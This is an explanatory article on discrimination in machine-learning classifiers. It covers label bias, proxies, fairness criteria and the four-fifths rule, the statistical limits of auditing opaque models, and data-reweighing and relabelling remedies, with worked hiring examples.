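# Preventing discrimination in machine learning, or detecting and correcting it afterwards

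## How a model comes to discriminate, and when one can act

Fairness in machine learning is a field of computer science, statistics and law. It studies how automated decision systems come to disadvantage people by race, sex, disability or another protected attribute (a trait on which the law or ethics forbids or limits unequal treatment), and what developers, buyers and regulators can do about it. Lenders use such systems to score loan applicants, employers to filter CVs, and US courts to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Before a model exists, the developer can change the data or the training. Once the model is finished, the developer or someone else can test it, explain its outputs or correct its decisions.

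US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice burdens a protected group without adequate justification. Software can have a disparate impact even if its author is not prejudiced. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an early and standard account of the problem, concluded that efforts to end prejudice would not be enough to solve it.

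### How a classifier learns from past decisions

Most of the systems at issue are classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories such as "hire" and "reject". A classifier is trained on a table with one row for each past case. Each row holds features, such as a job applicant's grades and years of experience, and a label, the recorded outcome the model is to predict. The training algorithm searches a family of functions for the one that makes the smallest errors on these rows. In the simplest family, the model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The output is a score, often an estimate of the probability that the label is positive, and a threshold turns the score into a decision.

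This procedure does not separate patterns worth learning from those that should be dropped. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022), the main textbook of the field, contrasts the link between smoking and cancer with the link between girls and the colour pink. Both are regularities in data. We can tell that the second is a stereotype only from social norms and moral judgement, which a learning algorithm does not have.

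Suppose an employer has records of 100 past applicants, from whom it hired 40 of the 60 men and 10 of the 40 women. The selection rate, meaning the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, was 40/60 = 67% for men and 10/40 = 25% for women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.375.

Suppose the table has a single feature, sex. The scores that best fit the records are then the past hiring rates, 0.67 for men and 0.25 for women. If the employer hires everyone who scores above 0.5, it hires every man and no woman. That rule agrees with 70 of the 100 past decisions (the 40 men hired and the 30 women turned down), more than any other rule based on sex alone. So the model does well by the usual measure, but the threshold has widened the gap in hiring rates from 67% for men and 25% for women to 100% and 0%. With more features the result is usually less stark,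 but the model still gives weight to whatever helps reproduce the old decisions.

The figures do not show why the employer hired so few women. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar toy case in which a model predicts performance ratings from college grades and an interview score. The model ignores group membership but still selects one group more often, because the other group's ratings are lower. The managers who wrote the ratings may have discriminated, the workplace may have been hostile to the lower-rated group, its members may have gone to worse schools, or the groups may have differed in some other way. The data alone cannot show how much each cause contributed, so anyone who wants to correct the model has to use a judgement from outside the data about which part of the gap is unjustified.

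### Four sources of discrimination

If the managers in the example turned down qualified women, each refusal enters the table as a negative example, and a model that reproduces the refusal counts as accurate. This is label bias, a systematic error in the recorded outcome. Replacing hiring decisions with later performance reviews makes the labels depend on the reviewers' judgment instead, which may also be biased. The textbook's starkest example is software that ranks people by physical attractiveness. Developers trained several such systems on human ratings, and all of them gave higher scores to people with lighter skin. An ordinary accuracy test will not reveal this bias, since the test cases usually come from the same records and contain the same errors.

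A model can also discriminate because its target is badly chosen, even if the records it learns from are correct. Developers use arrests to stand for crime, sales for job performance and grades for academic success. Where police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a model that predicts arrests perfectly will still give a skewed picture of crime. Barocas and colleagues regard errors in the target as more serious than errors in a feature, because a bias in the target's definition is certain to bias the predictions. Measuring the target exactly does not solve the problem. A court can record without error whether a defendant appeared for trial, but that record does not distinguish someone who could not get time off work from someone who was avoiding prosecution.

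A model can also discriminate because it has too little data on a minority. A random sample of the population contains fewer members of a minority by definition, and a model learns less about groups with few examples. This matters when the groups differ in ways that bear on the prediction. In some cultures most people share a small set of names, so an unusual name on an account is mild evidence that it is fake. In others unique names are normal and a common one is more suspicious. A model fitted mostly to users from the first kind of culture will misjudge which names are suspicious in the second. Overall accuracy can hide this. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, a model that errs on 32% of the minority and 2% of the majority has a total error rate of only 5%. Making the model more complex is a risky fix, because with few examples it starts to fit random noise.

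These faults can also compound after the model goes into use. Barocas and colleagues recount a 2016 study in which Lum and Isaac ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on police records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents for drug policing at about twice the rate of white residents, though the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates. When the simulation added the arrests from those patrols to the training data, the algorithm concentrated policing even more heavily on the same places.

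The fourth source is the proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Because of proxies, a model can still discriminate after the protected attribute is removed from its data, which is the remedy most people think of first.

### Why deleting the sex column does not help

Suppose the employer deletes sex from its table and trains the model on one remaining feature, whether the applicant's CV shows a career break. Suppose also that 32 of the 40 women and 6 of the 60 men had taken a break, and that the managers ignored breaks when hiring. They hired a quarter of the women and two thirds of the men, and these rates were the same for applicants with and without a break.

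| | Women: hires / applicants | Men: hires / applicants | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career break | 8 / 32 | 4 / 6 | 12 / 38 = 32% |
| No career break | 2 / 8 | 36 / 54 | 38 / 62 = 61% |

With sex removed from the table, the career break looks like a good predictor. A model with the same 0.5 threshold hires everyone without a break and nobody with one, so it hires 54 of the 60 men (90%) and 8 of the 40 women (20%). The impact ratio falls to 0.22, lower than the 0.375 of the managers whose decisions it copied. The model never received anyone's sex, and the managers had not considered career breaks in their decisions.

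Many weak proxies can replace a deleted column even when no single proxy is strong. In the textbook's example, women in the United States were slightly more likely than men to visit Pinterest, but the difference was far too small to identify anyone's sex. A browsing history holds hundreds of such hints, though, and together they can reveal it. Suppose each feature follows a normal distribution in two equally large groups, with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart, and the features are independent within each group. The best guess of a person's group is right 54% of the time from one feature, 84% from 100, and about 98% from 400. With 400 features, the deleted column is redundant, and a model that would have used it can rebuild essentially the same function from the remaining features.

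Proxies for protected attributes are easy to find in ordinary business data. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) lists education, income, occupation, working hours and keywords in a CV as proxies for gender; postcodes and criminal records as proxies for race; and personality tests as proxies for disability.

Deleting the proxies as well would be drastic, because in most real datasets a large share of the useful features correlate with a protected attribute. For example, how long someone has been programming correlates with gender, because boys in many societies start earlier, but it is also relevant to an employer assessing a programmer. Even removing the protected attribute itself can do harm. The right medication sometimes depends on race, where race tracks an underlying medical cause, and choosing medication independently of race can then hurt the patient.

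Researchers have therefore largely given up on "fairness through unawareness". Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, rejects it as naive for the same reason, that proxies encode the attribute indirectly. This failure creates a legal dilemma because, as Cofone explains in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, a decision-maker must ignore protected attributes to avoid disparate treatment but consider them to avoid disparate impact.

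### Measuring the disparity

To check whether a model or a correction has worked, one needs a definition of success. Write A for the protected attribute, Y for the true outcome (1 if favourable) and Ŷ for the model's decision (1 if favourable), and let P(… | …) stand for the probability of the first thing among people for whom the second holds. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across any two groups a and b:

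P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

An employer that made the same 50 hires under this rule would take 30 of the 60 men and 20 of the 40 women. The criterion is simple and needs no record of who was qualified, but for that reason a firm could satisfy it by picking carefully among men and carelessly among women, as long as it hired both at equal rates. The women it hired would then do worse on average, and the firm would have created their bad track record.

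Equalized odds brings in the outcome. It requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

Equalized odds requires that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group, and that the same holds among unqualified people. The result therefore depends on Y, the label that records who is qualified. If the employer uses its own past decisions as Y, a model that copies all 100 of them has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 for both sexes. It satisfies equalized odds while hiring 67% of the men and 25% of the women. Under label bias, a model can therefore meet this criterion by reproducing past discrimination.

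Base rates differ when the favourable outcome is more common in one group than in another. Barocas and colleagues prove that no classifier can then satisfy both criteria if its decisions carry any information about a yes-or-no outcome. A third popular criterion requires a given prediction to be equally reliable in every group. When base rates differ, a classifier that makes some false positives cannot satisfy this criterion together with either of the other two.

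US employment practice uses a cruder measure, the four-fifths rule. For each group it takes the impact ratio

impact ratio of group a = (selection rate of a) / (selection rate of the most selected group)

and looks for values below 0.8. The rule comes from the hiring guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, in which EEOC (1978) stated that federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. The example's 0.375 is far below the line. With men's hiring unchanged, the employer would have had to hire 22 women instead of 10 to clear it.

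The same guidelines allow exceptions to the rule in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 may still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant in statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's conduct discouraged a group from applying. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the difference could be due to chance. An employer that takes 3 of 5 men and 2 of 5 women has a ratio of 0.67 and fails, though taking one more woman would have made the rates equal. An employer that takes 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.9 and passes, though the gap is about seven standard errors wide, too large to plausibly be due to chance. Ferrara criticises fixed thresholds because they raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones, and proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group. The two approaches agree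 for the 100 applicants, where the gap is about four standard errors wide.

The rule may lose its official standing. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC listed the guidelines for rescission in July 2026, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Disparate impact law would remain in force after rescission because Congress wrote it into the statute. Researchers still commonly use the 0.8 threshold.

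Arguments over such definitions are older than machine learning. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American researchers who studied standardised tests and hiring proposed many of the criteria in use today and found that some were incompatible. According to Caton and Haas, they reached no consensus in the 1970s. Computer scientists took up the subject from 2008 in data mining, the search of large databases for patterns. They divided the work into discrimination discovery (finding biased rules in records of past decisions) and discrimination prevention (altering the data or the algorithm so that new rules would not repeat the old bias). Attention shifted to error rates in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. It reported that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants.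 The maker, Northpointe, answered that a given score was equally reliable for both groups. The number of publications on fairness rose sharply from that year on.

### When one can act

One can intervene at four successive stages: the data, the training, the audit and explanation of the finished model, and its outputs. Work on the data or the training is prevention, which changes what the model learns. Auditing and explanation are diagnosis, which looks for what the model has learned. Work on the outputs is compensation, which leaves the model as it is and changes how its scores are used.

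| Point of action | What someone does there | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Changes examples, weights, labels or features | The training data, usually with the protected attribute recorded |
| Training | Adds a fairness condition to the objective | The data, the protected attribute and control of the training run |
| Audit and explanation | Submits cases and compares or analyses the outputs | Queries to the model, and test cases whose group the auditor knows |
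| Outputs | Changes scores or decisions, usually with a threshold for each group | The scores, and usually each person's protected attribute at decision time |

A data intervention, or pre-processing, leaves the training software unchanged. One version, reweighing, gives some past cases more weight than others, such as the 10 women whom the employer did hire. Another changes the features so that, taken together, they carry no information about the protected attribute. Any model that computes its output from these features alone then satisfies demographic parity, whoever trains it and for whatever purpose. Cleaning each column separately is not always enough, because a combination of columns can still reveal the attribute. Whoever repairs the data also has no direct control over what the training then optimises.

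Constrained training (in-processing) does have that control, because it balances accuracy against fairness while the model is being trained. Barocas and colleagues therefore expect it to lose the least accuracy for a given level of fairness. But it requires access to the training process and the ability to change it, and a method built for one type of model may not work for another. An employer that buys its screening software from a vendor will normally have no such access.

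Output correction (post-processing) suits that employer better because it works on an opaque model, whose reasoning nobody can inspect, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The employer might hire men who score above 0.6 and women who score above 0.4, without retraining anything. The usual objection is that two applicants with the same score can get different answers because of their sex, and that the employer has to know each applicant's sex to give them. Prevention mostly avoids this, since it can use the protected attribute during training and not need it for real applicants.

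Diagnosis requires the least access to the model. Auditors often have only black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and see outputs. A regulator or journalist could send the employer's model pairs of applications that are identical except for sex and count how often the answer changes. A model that relies on career breaks would pass this test, because both applications in each pair have the same career history. To find the disparity, the auditor would have to submit applications from a realistic pool of men and women, including their career breaks, and compare the selection rates.

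## What can be proved about auditing an opaque model

An auditor who submits a pool of applications and compares selection rates sees only a sample of the decisions the model can make. How much the sample reveals about the rest is a mathematical question, and the answer depends heavily on whether the audited model is the one used to decide real cases. This section first assumes that it is, and that the auditor receives its genuine outputs.

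### How many cases an auditor needs

Demographic parity is the easiest criterion to check, because the auditor doesn't need to know who is qualified. The auditor draws people at random from each group, submits their applications and subtracts one group's selection rate from the other's. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022), which began the theory of efficient audit queries, uses this method as its baseline. Estimating the gap to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, so halving the error takes four times as many. With 100 people from each group and selection rates near one half, the estimate falls within about 14 percentage points of the true gap 95% of the time, whether the firm has ten thousand applicants or ten million.

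Equalized odds takes more data, because the auditor has to compare qualified people with qualified people and unqualified with unqualified. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, a paper that also criticises output correction, analysed a simple test for it. The auditor draws n random cases, computes the true and false positive rates of each group, and reports discrimination if either rate differs between the groups by more than α/2. With probability above 1 − δ, this test clears a model that has no gap and catches a model whose gap is at least α, provided that

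n > 16 log(32/δ) / (α² × P_min)

Here α is the smallest gap the auditor must detect, δ is the accepted risk of error, and log is the natural logarithm. P_min is the population share of the smallest combination of group and outcome, such as qualified women. The guarantee does not cover models whose gap lies between zero and α.

For α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a smallest share of 5%, the numerator is 16 × log 640 = 103.4 and the denominator is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so about 207,000 cases are enough.

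That many cases are sufficient but not necessary. The proof uses inequalities that hold for every model and every population, including conditions worse than most audits face. Suppose the minority is 10% of the population and half of each group is qualified, so the smallest combination of group and qualification is 5% of the population. The usual normal approximation then gives a sample of about 11,000, including about 560 people from the smallest combination, whereas the formula requires more than 10,000 people from that combination.

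On either calculation, the number of cases needed depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. If qualified women are 5% of the population, 19 of every 20 random cases don't help estimate how the model treats them. If the smallest group's share is 1%, the formula gives more than a million cases. By contrast, cutting the risk of error from 5% to 1% raises the figure by only a quarter. Sampling equal numbers from all four combinations would reduce the number needed from 11,000 to about 4,000, by the normal approximation. But the auditor would have to know who is qualified before drawing the sample, and often nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have performed.

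### Searching for the subgroup that loses out

A model can pass these tests for every protected attribute and still treat people with a particular combination of attributes badly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give a minimal example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Half the population is Black and half white, half of each race is male, and the model selects exactly the Black men and the white women. It selects half of each sex and half of each race, but rejects every Black woman and every white man.

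The obvious remedy is to check the combinations too, but their number grows fast. If a group's definition can require, exclude or ignore each of d yes-or-no attributes, five attributes give 242 groups and 18 give about 387 million. The data needed grow much more slowly, roughly in proportion to d, as Kearns and colleagues point out. They keep the demand for data down by weighting each group's disparity by the group's size:

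unfairness of group g = (share of the population in g) × |selection rate in g − overall selection rate|

Weighting unfairness by group size can hide discrimination against small groups. If the overall selection rate is one half and the model rejects every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population, the group's unfairness is only 0.005. An auditor who tolerates 0.01 would pass that model.

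The harder obstacle is computation. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a standard problem in learning theory. Given labelled data and a family of rules, the learner must find a rule that predicts the labels somewhat better than chance whenever the family contains a good enough one, even if no rule fits perfectly.

An auditor can treat the model's decisions as labels and try to predict them from the protected attributes alone. Suppose the model selects half of all people. If some group has unfairness γ, membership (or non-membership) of that group predicts the decisions with an accuracy of at least 1/2 + γ. Conversely, any rule with that accuracy identifies a group whose unfairness is at least γ/2. In the example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their selection rate is 0.5 below the average, so γ = 1/8.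 The rule "Black women are rejected and everyone else is selected" is correct for 75% of people, above the theorem's minimum of 62.5%.

A fast method that always found the mistreated group would therefore also solve the learning problem, which researchers believe has no fast general solution. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, there are populations in which no polynomial-time audit can find the mistreated group. A polynomial-time audit is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The result holds even for groups as simple as "has attributes A, B and C".

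That is a worst-case result, and ordinary learning methods often work well on problems that are hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to search for mistreated groups across 18 protected attributes in real data. If such a search finds a group, the auditor can confirm the disparity by counting, but a mistreated group may still exist even if the search finds nothing.

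*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) showed that finding an unfairly treated group remains hard even when the attributes follow a normal distribution and each group consists of the people on one side of a flat boundary. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended this to boundaries through the centre of the data, where every candidate group is exactly half the population, so small groups cannot be the cause of the difficulty. They proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee to find a group with even a fixed fraction of the worst unfairness, assuming the hardness of Learning With Errors, a problem about noisy equations on which cryptographers also rely.

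All these results describe how the work grows with the number of attributes. An auditor concerned only with sex, race and a few age bands can check every combination, and will probably have too few people in the smallest groups long before computing time becomes a problem.

### How much disparity a passed audit leaves possible

An audit certificate is supposed to remain valid for months, but the owner may retrain the model during that time, and the auditor has only a list of cases and the answers the model gave when it was audited. One can ask how large a disparity the model in use could have while still matching every answer on the list.

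Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, measured this for demographic parity in a fixed pool of people from two groups. Whichever cases the auditor checks, the answers remain compatible with a model whose gap exceeds that of the audited model by at least

(N − B) / s_max

or zero, if N is smaller than B. B is the number of cases the auditor checks, and s_max is the size of the larger group. N is the number of people for whom the opposite decision would widen the gap: the rejected members of the group with the higher selection rate, plus the selected members of the other group. Each check settles one person's decision. At least N − B of these people therefore remain unsettled, and each of them can account for at least 1/s_max of additional gap.

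Suppose each group has 500 members, the audited model selects half of each, and the auditor checks 200 cases. Then N = 250 + 250 = 500, and the bound is (500 − 200)/500 = 0.6. Although the audited model has no gap, even the best choice of 200 cases leaves the evidence compatible with a model that selects 80% of one group and 20% of the other.

The figure of 0.6 is a minimum, and it counts widening in one direction only. A theorem in Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, covers both directions. If the gap has a sign, positive when the first group does better and negative when the second does, the values compatible with the audit span a range of

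2 − (share of group 1 checked + share of group 2 checked)

In the example this is 2 − 200/500 = 1.6, so a gap of at least 0.8 remains possible in one direction or the other. To rule out a gap above 0.1, the auditor would have to check at least 900 of the 1,000 people.

If the model stays the same, a random sample of the same 200 people estimates the gap to within about 14 percentage points, as calculated above. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from the possibility that the model changes. The difference between the bound and the random sample's margin of error grows with the population. For two groups of 50,000, with half of each selected and 200 cases checked, the bound of Verma and colleagues is 0.996, while the random sample is about as accurate as before.

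Auditors usually also want the checked cases to be representative, so that the certificate reflects the model's actual gap. This makes the problem worse, because the auditor can no longer use every check on the cases that matter most for the bound. Verma and colleagues derive a version of the bound for audits that take equal numbers from each group and must estimate the gap to within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, the bound in the example rises from 0.6 to 0.79.

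These worst-case figures assume that the model in use could be any function that agrees with the checked answers, even one that would be useless for business. They measure what the evidence fails to rule out, not how likely a firm is to have such a model. They are still relevant to a regulator deciding how much to rely on a certificate, which is a practical question because some bias audits are mandatory, such as New York City's for hiring tools.

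### Choosing the questions better

In active auditing, an auditor with a limited number of queries uses each answer to decide what to ask next. Godinot and colleagues proved that, in the worst case just described, this works no better than randomly sampling the same number of people from each group. If the model could be any function, its decision on one person gives the auditor no information about its decision on anyone else. The range of possible gaps then depends only on how many people the auditor has checked in each group.

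The theorem applies only to guarantees that must still hold if the model changes, for a finite pool whose group memberships the auditor knows and a family of models flexible enough to produce every possible pattern of decisions. Godinot and colleagues extend the conclusion to models that can fit any labels on a limited number of cases while staying accurate elsewhere, as large modern models often can. That extension is less secure because it gives only a lower bound on the remaining uncertainty.

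Their toy example suggests that choosing cases carefully can be no better than choosing at random even when the model is not completely flexible. The model memorises decisions for some of 1,000 people and rejects the rest. With 100 checks, the best possible choice of cases stops beating random choice once the model can memorise decisions for about 70% of the people.

Yan and Zhang reached a similar result for the simpler task of estimating the current model's gap. They measure the flexibility of a family of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. When this dimension is much larger than 1/ε², for some populations no strategy needs substantially fewer queries than random sampling.

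An auditor can need far fewer queries when the model is simple. Suppose the auditor knows that the model is linear and that the features follow a normal distribution in each group. Yan and Zhang's method varies one feature at a time and uses a binary search to find where the decision flips, repeatedly halving the interval that contains the flip. The flip points give enough information about the model's weights to calculate the selection rate. For 20 features and an error of 0.01, this takes fewer than 600 queries per group, compared with about 9,600 for random sampling. The auditor must be able to submit invented cases, and the saving disappears when there are very many features.

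For other known families, Yan and Zhang keep track of every model that fits the answers so far and choose queries that narrow the range of gaps among them. When all the remaining models have nearly the same gap, the certificate holds for any of them, so the owner could switch between them without invalidating it. Finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable, but they give a randomised method that comes reasonably close if one can train models from the family efficiently. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) applies the same idea to language models behind an interface, using surrogate models to choose queries.

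Such guarantees can require far more queries than estimates do. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, a handful of random queries is enough to estimate the gap to within 0.25, however large the population. Guaranteeing the same precision against later changes takes a number of queries proportional to the size of the population.

### What would make a certificate last

Limiting the family of models also helps. When Verma and colleagues restricted the model in use to logistic regression or a small neural network, the gaps they could find after an audit were consistently smaller than their worst-case bounds. Godinot and colleagues found that checking 10% of a large dataset left little room for change in linear models but a great deal in some tree-based ones. A regulator who knows that a lender uses a simple scorecard can therefore conclude more from the same answers.

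Freezing the model would be impractical, since owners have good reasons to update it. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that Yan and Zhang's guarantee can require checking so many cases that the results practically determine the whole model. In their alternative, the owner declares the family of models it may move to, and the auditor identifies members of that family with the same selection gap as the audited model. The certificate covers a set of permitted updates and lapses if the owner moves outside that set.

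An auditor who already has reliable information about the right answers can also notice replies that do not fit it. According to Verma and colleagues, earlier work found that this works under certain conditions if the information stays private, but not if the firm has it too.

An auditor can also keep secret which cases it checks. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the firm and the auditor agree on a large pool of cases. The firm records its model's answer for every case and commits to the full set with a cryptographic fingerprint that would expose any later change. The auditor then retrieves the answers for a random subset, and encryption hides from the firm which cases these are. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which protects the firm's trade secrets. In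 calculations for three datasets, the probability of detecting false answers was often about twice that of an ordinary audit of the same size, but it remained very small where the smallest group made up 8% of the pool.

The composition of the query pool matters as much as the secrecy. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes that the model's owner build the pool, so that the queries reveal little about the model, and that the auditor choose from it. The auditor would then need an independent way to check that the pool resembles the people the model judges.

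A binding record of answers can show that the firm uses the same model afterwards only if the record also covers decisions made in service. Godinot and colleagues point to zero-knowledge proofs, which let a firm prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. Franzese and colleagues' system uses such proofs to verify fairness on the data that arrive during deployment. The drawbacks are the computation required and the need for the firm's active cooperation.

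The auditor can also keep checking. Repeated testing normally inflates the risk of a false alarm, because each new look at the data is another chance to be misled. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, in each round, sees the model's decision on one random member of each group. The money is then multiplied by

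1 + λ × (decision for group 0 − decision for group 1)

where a decision is 1 or 0 and λ is a stake chosen before the round. If the selection rates are equal, the expected multiplier is exactly 1. A classical inequality then limits the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units to 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore look after every round, and can report discrimination as soon as the total reaches 20, with a false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

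Suppose a model selects at the same rates as the employer that hired two thirds of the men and a quarter of the women. With a constant stake of 0.5 on the men, the money grows by half whenever the model selects the man and rejects the woman, which happens in half of all pairs. The money halves when the model does the opposite, which happens in one pair in twelve. The total reaches 20 after roughly 20 pairs on average. The actual method takes longer because it starts with a stake of zero and adjusts the direction and size of the bet based on the results.

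For a true gap Δ and a false-alarm risk δ, the expected number of rounds needed to detect the gap is at most of the order of (1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²δ)), which is close to the best that any such test can achieve. The test therefore detects large disparities quickly, and the auditor need not fix the sample size in advance. The auditor can also set a tolerated gap, but the test then takes longer when the true gap is only slightly larger.

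The test can also catch later changes, because the auditor can run it on the firm's live decisions. If a gap opens after a retraining and stays above some minimum, the test eventually detects it, with a delay after the change of the same order as for a gap present from the start. A gap that opens and soon closes may go unnoticed.

Access to scores as well as decisions can make sequential tests more informative, but *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) cautions that a test on scores is only a proxy for a test on decisions. Two groups can have the same average score but very different shares of members above the decision threshold.

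## How changes to training data reduce discrimination

Methods that change only the training data work without access to the model's internals, and the same altered data can be used to train a simple scorecard or a neural network. But these methods require access to the training data, so a firm that buys a finished model can't use them, and neither can an auditor with black-box access.

### Weights, labels and samples

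*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes three simple ways to equalise selection rates in a training table. All three keep the total number of favourable labels about the same, because a bank can grant only so many loans and a university can admit only so many students.

Reweighing gives each past case a weight that depends only on its group and its label:

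weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The weight for each combination of group and label is how common the combination would be if the label were unrelated to the group, divided by how common it actually is. The employer from the first section hired 40 of 60 men and 10 of 40 women, which is half of all applicants. If hiring had been unrelated to sex, hired women would make up 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of applicants. They make up 10%, so each gets a weight of 2.

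| | Applicants | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired women | 10 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 20 |
| Rejected women | 30 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 20 |
| Hired men | 40 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 30 |
| Rejected men | 20 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 30 |

After weighting, 20 of 40 women and 30 of 60 men have the favourable label, or 50% of each group. In training, a mistake about a hired woman counts three times as much as a mistake about a rejected woman.

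The weights also deal with the career break, the proxy that made the model worse than the managers when the employer deleted sex from the table. Hired applicants now account for 19 of the 38 weighted cases with a break and 31 of the 62 without one. Both rates are 50%, so a break no longer predicts hiring. The rates match exactly only because the managers ignored breaks when comparing applicants of the same sex.

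The finished model doesn't need an applicant's sex as an input, but the employer can compute the weights only if it recorded the sex of past applicants. Reweighing is easy to implement because the fairness toolkit AIF360 includes it as a ready-made step.

Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging, changes the recorded outcomes themselves. The number of swaps needed is

swaps = gap in selection rates × women × men / all applicants

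which here is 0.417 × 40 × 60 / 100 = 10. The employer first trains a preliminary model on the original table and uses it to score everyone. It then changes the ten highest-scoring rejected women to "hired" and the ten lowest-scoring hired men to "rejected". Kamiran and Calders pick these borderline cases because changing them should do the least damage to accuracy. A weakness is that the scores come from a model trained on the biased records. If the managers marked women down for something in their CVs, a qualified woman with that feature gets a low score and keeps her rejection.

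Relabelling also makes the table inaccurate, since ten women whom the employer rejected are now listed as hired. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, warn that changing labels or features may be unlawful because it could count as training on falsified data. This is partly why they recommend weights, which leave the recorded data unchanged.

A recent method changes the protected attribute itself. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) re-record some members of the favoured group who had good outcomes as members of the other group, until group and label are uncorrelated. The employer would list 20 of the 40 hired men as women. Xiao and colleagues prefer this method because relabelling and resampling also disturb the links between the label and all the other features.

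The third method, resampling, is for learning algorithms that can't use weights. The employer draws a new table whose group sizes match the weighted totals: 20 hired women (drawn with repeats from the original 10), 20 rejected women, 30 hired men and 30 rejected men. The draw can be random within each group. In a variant called preferential sampling, the employer duplicates and removes borderline cases first, on the theory that discrimination was most likely to change the outcome for these people.

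### Equal labels, unequal decisions

Balancing the labels doesn't guarantee balanced predictions. Suppose the table also shows who holds a professional certificate, which the managers valued in both sexes.

| | With certificate: hires / applicants | Without: hires / applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 36 / 46 | 4 / 14 |
| Women | 6 / 12 | 4 / 28 |

The weights are the same as before, because they depend only on sex and outcome. Suppose the certificate is the model's only input. After reweighing, 67% of certificate holders and 26% of the others have the favourable label, so a model with a 0.5 threshold hires every holder and nobody else. It hires 46 of 60 men (77%) and 12 of 40 women (30%), an impact ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.375 for the managers' own decisions. A model trained on the unweighted table would have made the same decisions.

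The labels are balanced between the sexes, but the certificate still predicts the label within each sex, and more men have one, so a model's predictions can still differ by sex. Kamiran and Calders' results show a milder version of this. They used preferential sampling to remove the gap from census income data, and a decision tree trained on the result still had a gap of 3.3 percentage points in its predictions, down from 16.5. To offset the proxies, Xiao and colleagues search for the correlation between group and label that gives the best results in the model's predictions, instead of setting it to zero.

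Jiang and Nachum also work from the predictions. Their procedure trains a model, measures its selection rates, raises the weights of favourable examples in whichever group the model selects too rarely, and trains again, for a set number of rounds. The developer still doesn't need access to the inner workings of the learning algorithm, but has to run it many times, and the resulting weights suit that algorithm in particular. The online textbook *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* notes that the distinction between changing the data and constraining the training is not always clear.

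Some algorithms barely respond to the altered data. Nearest-neighbour methods, which classify a case by looking up the most similar past cases, have no natural way to use weights. Weights also have little effect on a model flexible enough to reproduce every training label exactly, because it makes no training errors for them to act on. The effect of relabelling also depends on the algorithm, and Kamiran and Calders found that it seemed to carry over better to decision trees, which react to small changes in the data, than to methods that resist noise.

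### Changing the features

If a feature reveals which group people belong to, the developer can change the features instead of the labels. A method that Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2015 gives each group the same distribution of every feature while keeping the order of people within the group. Suppose five men have 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years of experience and five women have 0, 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the developer uses midpoints, the most experienced man and the most experienced woman both get 8.5, the next pair get 6.5, and so on down to 1. The new values preserve the ranking within each sex, but a person's sex can no longer be inferred from them. The developer can also move the values only part of the way, which keeps more of the original information but leaves some of the gap between the groups.

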